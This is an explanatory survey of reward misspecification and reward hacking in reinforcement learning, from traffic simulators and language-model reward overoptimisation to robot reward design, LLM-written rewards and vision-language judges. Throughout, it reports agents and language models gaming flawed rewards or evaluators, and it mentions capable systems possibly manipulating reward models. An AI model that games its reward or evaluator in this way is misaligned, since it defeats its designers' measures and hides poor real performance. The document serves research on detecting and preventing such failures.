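The nine flawed rewards were of three kinds. Some included the right considerations but weighted them wrongly, for example by penalizing lane changes too little in a traffic task. Others used the wrong quantity to measure a goal, such as average speed instead of journey time. One had too narrow a scope, measuring speed only near where two roads merge.

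Pan and colleagues varied capability mainly by changing the size of the neural network. In the traffic simulator, they also rounded the cars' accelerations to coarser or finer steps. In the pandemic simulator, they changed how many people took tests, which made the agent's information about infections more or less noisy. In Riverraid, they compared agents after different amounts of training.

In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Finer control of the cars and more testing in the pandemic left the proxy return about the same but lowered the true return. In Riverraid, both returns rose early in training, and then the true return fell. In a 2021 workshop version, Pan and colleagues wrote that more capable agents "typically" exploit the flaws better. They changed this to "often" in the final version, which describes five cases in nine more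 accurately.

Laidlaw and colleagues' later tests in three of these simulators showed that the losses can be large, although the tests didn't vary the agents' capability. In the diabetes simulator, they also swapped the two rewards. Pan and colleagues had trained agents to reduce health risk and counted the extra expense as the failure, while Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents to save money and counted the harm to health as the failure. A patient with good insurance might be happy with Pan and colleagues' "hacking" agent. The experiments show that optimising one reward can lower another, but the researchers choose which one to treat as the true reward.

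### The car that stops on the ramp

In one traffic task, the agent controls a car that has to join a motorway from a ramp. When the agent has a small network, the car merges, and the cars already on the motorway slow down to let it in. When the agent has a larger network, the car stops and blocks the ramp, as the cars in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests did.

Suppose ten cars each have a kilometre to travel. If the tenth car merges, all ten average 20 metres per second and arrive after 50 seconds. If it stops on the ramp, the other nine average 25 metres per second and arrive after 40 seconds. The average speed of the ten cars then rises from 20 to 22.5 metres per second. Their average journey time also rises, from 50 to 66 seconds if the simulation ends after five minutes, and it rises further if the simulation runs longer.

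Pan and colleagues use the term "phase transition" for a threshold in capability at which the agent's behaviour changes qualitatively and its true return drops sharply. They found a phase transition in four of the five cases where the true return fell.

A threshold like this can arise even when every skill improves smoothly. Suppose an agent with skill c can earn a proxy return of 20 + c by merging or 14 + 2c by blocking the ramp. The true return from merging equals its proxy return, while the true return from blocking is 0.

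| Skill | Proxy return from merging | Proxy return from blocking | What the agent does | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 22 | Merges | 24 |
| 5 | 25 | 24 | Merges | 25 |
| 7 | 27 | 28 | Blocks | 0 |

Someone who tested agents up to a skill of 5 would see the true return rise by one point for each point of skill, and would predict a true return of 27 for the agent that actually gets 0. Testing more weak agents would only increase their confidence in that prediction. The proxy return also gives little warning, because it keeps rising through the threshold. This is a problem for engineers who test a small model to find out whether a large one will be safe.

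Later studies also found evidence of thresholds in language models. In one coding environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found hacking only above a certain model size, and only in models that probing showed had learned to predict what the automatic evaluator would accept. Such thresholds may be partly predictable. *SimHack* (2026) describes a method that learns from reference runs to forecast, before training, when detectable hacking will begin. Its forecasts held up when the researchers changed the model size, the learning rate or the order of the prompts. It's less clear that the method would help with a kind of hack that never appeared in the reference runs.

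### Looking for odd behaviour

An agent can earn a high proxy return while blocking a ramp, so Pan and colleagues proposed detecting reward hacking from the agent's behaviour instead. A detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked, and an unknown policy, and must classify whether the unknown one is hacking. Their baseline detectors measured how differently the two policies choose actions.

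They scored each detector by how often it would rank a hacking policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task. Detection is difficult partly because a policy can differ from the trusted one by driving better, and partly because small differences in action can matter a great deal, as they did with insulin doses in the diabetes simulator.

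### Gold and proxy reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied language models trained to write answers that people prefer. Collecting enough human judgements to measure overoptimisation would have been expensive, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model. It labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller proxy reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) to predict those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

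They optimised with reinforcement learning and, separately, with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method moved the policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the final and starting policies. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

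The gold score rose and then fell, and simple curves fitted it well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. Roughly, α describes how fast the score rises at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 at a distance of 2.5 and falls back to zero at a distance of 5. Halving β doubles both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs.

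Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Overoptimisation in this setting was therefore gradual and fairly predictable, unlike the sudden changes in the traffic simulator.

Results for individual questions were less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of ten was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100 answers, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. So the gold model makes mistakes too. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, which measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model but not the gap between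 the gold model and what people want.

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. As their size grew, β fell smoothly and the peak gold score rose. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. The researchers had expected it to overoptimise sooner, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. The result was similar whether the reward model had 12 million or 3 billion parameters.

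### Where the two studies differ

The studies agree that training for too long can reduce true return, as it did for the Riverraid agent and the language models. They differ on larger policies, which exploited the flaw more than smaller ones in several of Pan and colleagues' environments but not in Gao and colleagues' tests.

A KL penalty can't explain this, because Gao and colleagues set it to zero when they compared policy sizes. When they tried one, it had much the same effect as stopping early. Their measure of optimisation might matter more, since they compared policies that had moved equally far from their starting points, while Pan and colleagues compared trained agents. But the larger language model moved less in the same number of training steps, so comparing the two models after equal training would not have made the larger one look more prone to overoptimisation.

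The difference in setting is a more likely explanation. A driving agent starts out knowing nothing, and a bigger network may let it learn a strategy that a smaller one can't represent or find. Gao and colleagues' language models had already learned from vast amounts of text and from human demonstrations, so both sizes could write almost any kind of answer before receiving any reward. Gao and colleagues suggest that extra size may only have made the policy better at imitating those demonstrations. The flaws also differed. The traffic reward has one large loophole that takes some skill to exploit, while a learned reward model has many errors, some of which a policy can reach by writing slightly unusual answers.

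Gao and colleagues cautioned against extrapolating their curves to much stronger models. They thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, but that more capable systems might do so, perhaps after an abrupt change beyond which the trends would no longer hold.

Capability in these studies covers a larger network, finer steering, better testing and longer training, all of which help an agent to maximise a reward. Both studies varied capability within one task at a time. The ramp car with the largest network still only joins a motorway, and the 6-billion-parameter policy answered the same kinds of prompts as the smaller one. The studies therefore don't directly test the part of Dewey's principle that concerns generality. They also didn't vary autonomy, for instance by changing how often a person checked the agent.

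### Larger policies since 2022

Later experiments, mostly with language models, have found larger policies to be more prone to hacking, less prone and about the same.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that larger policies exploited a flawed reward no more than smaller ones did. They trained policies to answer medical questions, with a weak model checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the checker had newly begun to accept and measured the share that three much stronger models all rejected. The share started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters alike. When they trained the smallest policy with a stronger checker, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

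*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which larger models hacked the reward less. The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, but the reward depended only on the form of the answer and favoured refusing. The share of answers that a stronger model classed as hacking fell from 42.6 per cent with 2 billion parameters to 18.3 per cent with 32 billion. Even so, 54.9 per cent of the largest model's answers were worse than before reinforcement learning. The effect of size also depended on the training algorithm. In a harsher test, which rewarded a single refusal phrase and penalised everything else, hacking fell from 67.2 per cent with 2 billion parameters to 45.5 per cent with 8 billion under one algorithm, but stayed at 67 to 68 per cent under another.

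Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that larger policies began to decline earlier in training, but only with some judges. They trained models to write stories and used a separate 32-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, the gold rating of the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 training steps, that of the 4-billion policy after about 320, and those of the two smaller policies at around 460, near the end of the run. The 8-billion policy still had the highest peak, so it would have been the best choice if training had stopped there. With judges that gave only a verdict, larger policies reached higher gold ratings and showed no such early decline.

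Some of this variation may come from how easily a model can earn the reward without hacking. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), language models returned to hacking when correct solutions earned too little reward. One model no longer did so when the researchers gave it easier problems. Limiting how many correct solutions counted in each training step made the hacking return sooner. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most of the five models also hacked more as games became harder. In *SpecBench* (2026), stronger coding models tended to have smaller reward-hacking gaps, though the gaps were never zero.

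A more capable agent can find more hacks, but it can also succeed more often without them. If it can earn the full reward without hacking, it may hack less. On the motorway, even a car that merges well slows the traffic behind it, so blocking the ramp can still earn more. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yao and colleagues' reward also favoured refusing harmless questions, and their larger models still hacked less.

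### Larger reward models since 2022

The finding that better reward models allow more optimisation has held up fairly well. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the policy's stories kept improving when the judges were larger than the policy, most clearly when the judges output only a verdict.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of comparison data limits the gain. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they proved that

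gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit, so allowing a larger K is useful only up to a point that depends on the data.

The limit rises slowly with more data. If p is 1 and K is large enough, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the limit by 37 per cent, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted shape with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion, and it fitted the peak scores closely. They used best-of-n sampling and a related reweighting of answers, and did not train policies by reinforcement learning.

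Larger reward models aren't always more robust, however. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit the model. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse on most types of exploit than several smaller models, including one with 3 billion.

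## 2021 to 2026: how experts and language models write robot rewards

The 2022 experiments on capability used rewards that researchers had made flawed on purpose. People trying to write a good reward also make mistakes, and a few studies since 2021 have counted them. Language models have also begun to write rewards.

### Fourteen terms for a four-legged robot

Most walking robots now learn in simulation from a weighted sum of small rewards and penalties, which the simulator calculates at every time step. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) lists fourteen such terms for a four-legged robot that has to move and turn at a commanded speed. The last column below gives each term's purpose, inferred from its formula.

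| Term | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Match to commanded speed | 5 | Makes the robot go where its user wants |
| Match to commanded turning speed | 5 | Makes it turn as its user wants |
| Gait | 10 | Keeps the legs moving in a regular pattern |
| Time each foot spends in the air, beyond 0.175 seconds | 5 | Prevents shuffling |
| Foot clearance, with a target of 8 centimetres | 5 | Prevents dragging feet |
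| Change in action since the last step | −1.5 | Prevents jitter |
| Differences in air time between feet | −1 | Prevents limping |
| Rolling and pitching of the body | −2 | Prevents rocking |
| Tilt of the body | −5 | Prevents leaning |
| Speed of a foot while it touches the ground | −1 | Prevents skidding |
| Squared force on the feet | −0.00002 | Prevents stamping |
| Joint torque | −0.0005 | Prevents straining the motors |
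| Joint acceleration | −0.0002 | Prevents jerky movements |
| Joint speed | −0.015 | Prevents flailing |

Other groups explain similar terms in words. In *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025), the air-time reward favours distinct steps over shuffling, and another term discourages an overly wide stance. The robot receives the air-time reward only while the foot stays below half a metre, presumably so that it can't gain reward by taking very high steps. *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026) defines a stumble as a horizontal force on a foot that is more than five times the vertical force, which might happen when a toe hits a kerb.

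The weights can't be compared directly, because the terms have different units. The foot-force penalty can be large despite its small weight, because its formula squares the force. The penalty is 0.07 per step when four feet each press down with 30 newtons, and 1.8 when a single foot lands with 300 newtons.

The balance between rewards and penalties matters too. The speed term is 5 × exp(−error), so a robot told to walk at 1 metre per second earns 5 for doing so and 1.84 for standing still. If this were the only reward and walking incurred penalties of more than 3.16 per step, the best policy would be to stand still.

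Designers have no theory for choosing these weights. *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses many of the same formulas for a small humanoid, with the same weights for rocking and leaning, but its gait reward has a weight of 0.75 instead of 10. In *CLOT* (2026), another humanoid controller, the penalties range from −0.0001 for one kind of excessive torque to −200 for an attempt that ends early. *OmniRetarget* (2025) calls reward engineering "often the main difficulty in humanoid RL" and describes the tuning as tedious and fragile.

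Some recent controllers are trained with far fewer reward terms. *OmniRetarget* uses five, because its robot learns by copying clean recordings of human movement. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* that humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms, but they used fewer than ten. They trained two different humanoids to walk with nearly the same reward, in 15 minutes on one graphics card. They started with weak penalties and strengthened them as the robots learned to stay upright, which made exploration easier.

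These results suggest that reward design for a familiar task can get easier over time, but part of the specification has moved from the reward into termination rules and recordings of human motion. Seo and colleagues end an attempt when the robot's torso touches the ground, and *OmniRetarget* ends one when an object strays more than a metre from its reference path. A recording of a person lifting a box contains much of what a designer would otherwise have to write down, but someone has to make the recording.

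### Driving rewards under which crashing pays

Weighted sums are also common in research on self-driving cars. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers and examined ten of them closely, mostly with help from the papers' authors. They developed eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

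| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include shaping that may change the best policy? | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping, and none of the eight examined closely gave a safety guarantee |
| Does it rank behaviour as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Does it tolerate too much risk? | All 9 did |
| Do trained policies exploit a loophole? | No blatant cases, but one car hugged the middle of a race track |
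| Does it leave out outcomes that matter? | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Does it count an outcome twice? | No count; penalties for collisions and for repairs can overlap |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 groups that described their process did |
| Does the paper describe the task fully? | 9 of 10 did not |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. The paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, had this reward:

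r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Here d is progress in metres, v is speed in kilometres per hour, and c is collision damage from 0 to 1. The last two variables, s and o, measure how much of the car is on the pavement and in the opposite lane. Suppose the car covers 500 metres of a one-kilometre route, reaches 60 kilometres per hour, swerves fully into the opposite lane and is completely wrecked. It earns 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501, which is more than the 0 it would earn by staying parked. The damage lowers the reward by as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress would. A safe drive earns more, at 1,003, because the crashed car gets no reward for the rest of the route.

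Two of the nine rewards did rank staying parked above a certain crash, so the third check asks how much risk of a crash they accept. Let G be the return, and let p be the share of trips that succeed. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

One of the two rewards is for crossing an intersection. It adds 1 for getting across, and subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for each fifth of a second. A successful crossing takes four seconds and earns 0.8, waiting for the full 20 seconds earns −1, and crashing halfway earns −10.1. Driving therefore earns the same as waiting, on average, if 83.5% of crossings succeed, which is about five successful crossings for every crash. Since a crossing is about 20 metres long, the reward favours driving over staying parked unless the car crashes more than about once every 110 metres.

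The strictest of the nine rewards allowed about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. The collision penalty in the intersection reward would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 to require driving even as safe as the drunk teenagers'.

A penalty that large could teach a policy early in training never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. Their audit shows that the rewards poorly expressed what people want from a car. It doesn't show that the trained cars crashed this often, since most of the papers evaluated their policies by other measures, such as the share of successful trips.

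Finding these faults is much easier than writing a reward without them. For example, rewarding the fraction of the route that the car completes gives the same average score to a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway and one that cancels half its trips and completes the others, though the researchers would much rather use the second. They suggest expressing every outcome in money, using official figures such as the $11.6 million that the US Department of Transportation assigned to a statistical life in 2020.

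### Thirty experts and a thirsty agent

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92 per cent of 24 surveyed reinforcement learning experts had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers also watched 30 people design rewards this way, for a task small enough that the researchers could check every reward they wrote.

An agent moves around a grid of 16 or 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. It is hungry again one step after it stops eating. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

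The participants came from four American research universities, and more than half were doctoral students. They had an hour to choose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. Sixteen of the 30 submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but not when the two were far apart.

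One participant gave the agent a reward per step of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, 0.3 for being only hungry and −0.35 for being only thirsty. If the food is nine steps from the water, the best policy under these seemingly sensible rewards is never to eat. The agent earns 2.7 on the way to the food, about 10 while it eats, and −9 on the way back, when it is hungry and thirsty. That totals about 3.7 over 28 steps, even if the agent never gets thirsty on the way to the food. Staying at the water and drinking for 28 steps earns up to 8.4.

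Most participants (83 per cent) ranked the four states by how good they were, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. The same oversight had caused the bicycle to circle in 1998. Nearly all participants added rewards for intermediate steps, although any of the available algorithms could have learned from the plain score.

A reward that works with one learning algorithm can also fail with another. Booth and colleagues tested 107 of the participants' rewards with four algorithms. Across 5,000 training attempts, one reward led to an average of about 46 steps without hunger per attempt with the DDQN algorithm (a total score of 232,055), but almost none with A2C (a total score of 107). In a larger test of 5,196 rewards with a simpler algorithm, the ranking of the rewards at a discount factor of 0.99 had almost no relation to their ranking at 0.8.

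The participants made this mistake as well. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant replaced a reward that scored 138,092 with one that scored 1,031. But Booth and colleagues counted any difference above 20,000, which is only four steps per attempt, so some of the 15 mistakes may have been minor.

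The study covers one toy task and one hour of work, and engineers with several weeks might do better. They would also have more to get wrong, because a walking robot's reward can have 14 weights and 14 formulas.

### Eureka's loop

If experts find rewards by trial and error, a computer can do much of the trying. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, in the following loop:

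1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, with any existing reward removed, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. The system trains a policy in simulation on each reward that runs without errors.
3. A fitness function F, which people wrote beforehand, scores how well each policy does the task.
4. The system picks the reward with the best score and sends GPT-4 a report on how F and each part of that reward changed during training.
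5. GPT-4 writes 16 revised rewards, and the system tests them in the same way.

Each run has five rounds of 16 rewards, and the researchers made five runs per task, for a total of 400 candidates.

The revisions can correct serious mistakes. For example, GPT-4's first draft of a reward for turning an object in a robot hand added the distance between the fingertips and the object, so moving the fingers away would have increased the reward. A later version rewarded closeness. When GPT-4 saw only the values of F rather than the detailed reports, scores on one set of tasks fell by 28.6 per cent on average.

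Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its rewards matched or beat those written by the tasks' expert designers on 24 of the 29, and the average normalised improvement was 52 per cent. A simulated hand trained in stages with a Eureka reward also learned to spin a pen rapidly, which no one had achieved before.

The comparison favoured Eureka because it chose among hundreds of rewards using the same F that later measured its success. The experts also had an advantage, since the training settings had been tuned to suit their rewards. Eureka could also start from an expert's reward, and in the tasks where the researchers tried this, the combination did better than either Eureka or the expert alone. The researchers suggest that people know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them.

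### Onto a real robot

A reward that works in simulation may be useless on a real robot. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested this with the Go1, a small four-legged robot that had to walk along a five-metre track at 2 metres per second. They extended Eureka by asking for safe and steady movement in the prompt, and by having GPT-4 also choose how much to vary the simulator's physics, such as friction and the robot's mass. Varying the physics helps a policy cope with differences between the simulator and the real world.

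| Reward | Varied physics in training | Real speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | Yes, with ranges set by experts | 1.32 |
| Eureka | No | 0 |
| DrEureka | No | 1.21 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 versions | Yes | 1.66 |
| DrEureka, best of 16 versions | Yes | 1.83 |

The original Eureka policy didn't walk at all. Varied physics can't explain why DrEureka's reward did better in the third row, so the safety instruction is probably the reason. The average of 1.66 is a fairer comparison with the experts than the best result, because the researchers picked the best version by testing all 16 on the robot.

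Ma and colleagues explain why the instruction was necessary. In simulation, a policy can often score higher by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally, so the search tends to favour rewards that leave out penalties for doing so. The fitness function for this task measured only speed. At each step it gave

F = exp(−(v − 2)²/0.25),

where v is the forward speed. A policy that wore out the motors at exactly 2 metres per second would get a perfect score.

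With the safety instruction, GPT-4 wrote this reward:

R = exp(−|v − 2|) · exp(−5|h − 0.34|) · exp(−5g) · L · exp(−0.1a)

Here h is the height of the torso in metres, g measures its tilt, and a is the change in action since the last step. L is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise. Because the factors are multiplied, speed can't make up for bad posture as it could in a weighted sum. A robot at exactly the right speed with its torso 20 centimetres too low gets a reward of at most 0.37, and one with a joint beyond its limit gets 0.

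The prompt asked for something corresponding to each of the five factors: a speed of 2 metres per second, a torso height of 0.34 metres, an upright posture, smooth movement and joints within their limits. People had therefore already decided what the reward should measure, and GPT-4 chose the formulas and the numbers that set the factors' relative importance.

DrEureka was also useful for a task without an existing reward, balancing on a yoga ball. The robot stayed on for 15 seconds on average in the laboratory, with a strap to catch it, and for over four minutes in outdoor tests. In a third task, turning a cube in a robot hand, the best policy turned the cube almost three times as far as the experts' policy, but the average one was only moderately better and dropped the cube sooner.

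### The measure that steers the search

Eureka's search is a version of the optimal reward problem from around 2010, with F as the designer's objective and a language model proposing the rewards. The search selects rewards only by their F scores, so it does not protect anything that F leaves out, and the designer's difficulty becomes specifying F rather than the reward.

Ma and colleagues acknowledged that F may not match what people want, and showed this with a simulated humanoid that learned to run. In one version, a person replaced F by watching the results and describing in words what to change. Twenty users then compared videos of this humanoid with videos of one trained on the best reward found using F. A large majority preferred the one trained with human feedback, which ran more slowly but had a safer and more stable gait.

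Writing F can still be easier than writing a reward, because F doesn't have to guide learning. For a robot that stacks bricks, F can check whether a stack exists at the end. Keeping F apart from the reward also follows Knox and colleagues' advice to define the true objective separately from any shaping. Choosing the best of 400 policies optimises F less strongly than training a policy to maximise it directly, but it still favoured policies that overworked the motors.

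For other tasks, such as driving, F is no easier to write than a reward, because both require the designer to define good performance. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) notes that automated reward design still depends on human-engineered metrics. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which concerns a racing game, assumes that F is unavailable during the search. It points out that success may be too vague or complex to define as a number, and that F may be too expensive to use during training if it relies on human experts.

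### Generated rewards that agents exploited

Rewards written by a language model can be very unreliable if they aren't tested and revised. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, write rewards for 13 simulated tasks. Nine were in grid worlds, and four involved robots or simple running and hopping bodies.

In the grid task DoorKey, the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated reward gave 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles to collect it and completed the task only about 5 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this failure "reward flooding". In other cases the language model made errors about the simulator, such as mixing up the codes for different actions.

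These are average success rates, in per cent, for four of the grid tasks:

| Task | No added reward | Model's first reward | After revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, larger grid | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

In the last two tasks, the generated rewards did worse than no added reward. In DoorKey, the choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96 per cent of the variation in success, though the estimate is imprecise. Someone who asked the model for a single reward might therefore get one that nearly always worked or one that almost never did.

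To revise a reward, the program briefly trained an agent on it and looked for known faults. It flagged possible hacking if the average return was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. This check requires a separate measure of success, as Eureka does, and can raise false alarms. In a small experiment on KeyCorridor, success rose from 71 to 100 per cent when Wang and colleagues switched the check off.

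Much of the benefit of revising a reward may come from better instructions. The prompt for revision included a list of common mistakes, but the prompt for the first reward did not. When both prompts contained the same guidance, revision had no statistically clear advantage in any of six comparisons, which covered two tasks and three language models, including the much stronger Claude Opus 5. A complete description of the simulator also eliminated the mixed-up action codes. The tasks were small, so the results don't show how often the best current models write faulty rewards for real robots.

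Automation makes reward design easier when someone can measure success with little effort and will test the result on a real robot. Suppose tuning a reward takes an engineer five days and writing a fitness function takes one. A robot that does 1,000 different jobs would then need 1,000 days of work instead of 5,000. The total still grows with the number of jobs, and any of the 1,000 fitness functions could be wrong. To avoid writing one for each job, some researchers instead use a trained model to determine from video whether the robot succeeded.

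## 2023 to 2026: vision-language models as judges of robot behaviour

Designers can write a separate measure of success for each job only if they know the jobs in advance. They can't know them all for a robot that runs a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A user can ask such a robot to put a toy monkey on a towel, or the towel on the monkey, and nobody will have written a reward for either task.

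A short program could check where the monkey ended up in a simulator, but in a real room the reward usually has to come from a person or a camera. Since about 2023, researchers have used vision-language models to turn camera video into rewards. The model receives the instruction and a video of the attempt, and its answer becomes the reward. In principle, one model can provide rewards for any instruction a user can put into words.

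### From a video to a number

The simplest method requires no extra training. A researcher asks an existing model whether a video shows the robot completing the task, and uses the model's probability for the answer "true" as the reward. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that such scores often need rescaling or a threshold before they are usable.

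A vision-language model that has not been trained as a judge can reward failed attempts. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg, using such a model to decide whether each attempt had succeeded. The model often reported success when the arm had only picked up the nut. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task.

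Their remedy changes the wording of the instruction and leaves the judge as it is. A second vision-language model proposes new wordings, and a program tests each one on clips from a few demonstrations, many of which stop before the task is complete. A wording scores

(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted).

The second weight is small because false successes cause most of the harm. But this score can also be exploited, since a wording that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.00, while one that accepts every finished clip and 2 per cent of the unfinished ones scores only 0.99. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore repeated the search from different starting points and kept the best result. The new wordings led to better policies in simulation, and a real robot arm learned to put a lid on a pot without a hand-written reward.

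Other groups train the judge on robot videos. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained three versions of one model to answer different questions:

| Question | Reward |
|---|---|
| Which of these two frames is closer to the goal? | +1 if the later one, −1 if the earlier one |
| How far along is the task? | 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1 |
| Is the task complete? | 1 or 0 |

They labelled the videos automatically by treating time as progress, so the middle frame of a successful attempt counted as half done. Real progress is less even, since a robot may spend most of an attempt lining up a key with a lock. Zhang and colleagues add that when a robot must move several objects, picking up the first can look almost the same as picking up the second.

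Training reduced the progress score's average error from 0.378 to 0.302, measured against the same time-based labels. The score still matched the label exactly only 13.9 per cent of the time. Despite these errors, using it as a reward improved simulated policies beyond what they had learned by imitation, as did the other two rewards.

### A success label for every attempt

Several leading general robot policies learn from a simpler signal, which is whether the attempt succeeded. *π\*0.6* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a policy that learned to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. Each attempt gets a label for success or failure, and the reward at each step is

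- 0 on the last step of a successful attempt,
- −C on the last step of a failed attempt,
- −1 on every other step.

The robot therefore gets a higher return by finishing sooner. C has to be large, or failing quickly would give a higher return than succeeding slowly. Suppose folding a shirt takes 1,000 steps, for a return of −999, and the robot can ruin the attempt after 100 steps. If C is 500, ruining it gives a higher return, −599. Folding the shirt gives the higher return only if C is above 900.

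The same formula works for almost any task, so nobody has to design a separate reward for making espresso. Only the success label is specific to that task. A second network learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until success, which lets the training program identify actions that turned out better than expected. Expert operators also take control during some attempts to correct mistakes, and training treats their corrections as good actions.

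Fleets of robots learn in a similar way. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), 16 two-armed robots shared one policy for eight tasks, including restocking groceries. The policy learned from sparse rewards and human interventions, and reached an average success rate of 95 per cent. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which used 96 robots, operators labelled outcomes and reset scenes.

An operator who already has to reset the scene can record success or failure with little extra effort. Labelling becomes laborious when robots work without an operator. If 96 robots each finished an attempt every three minutes, someone would have to judge 1,920 attempts an hour. Autonomy therefore creates much of the demand for automatic judges, but it also removes the person who would notice a bad judgement.

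### RoboReward

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tried to replace the human label. In a simulator, where they knew the correct answers, they first compared three kinds of learned judgement: success or failure, a progress score between 0 and 1, and a whole-number progress score from 1 to 5. Policies trained with either progress score did nearly as well as those trained with the simulator's record of success, but policies trained with the learned success-or-failure judgement did significantly worse. A success-or-failure reward worked well when it was correct, but it was harder to learn.

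The scale runs from 1 to 5 because people can apply it consistently. A 1 means no relevant change, a 3 means good progress with major requirements unmet, and a 5 means the final state satisfies the whole instruction.

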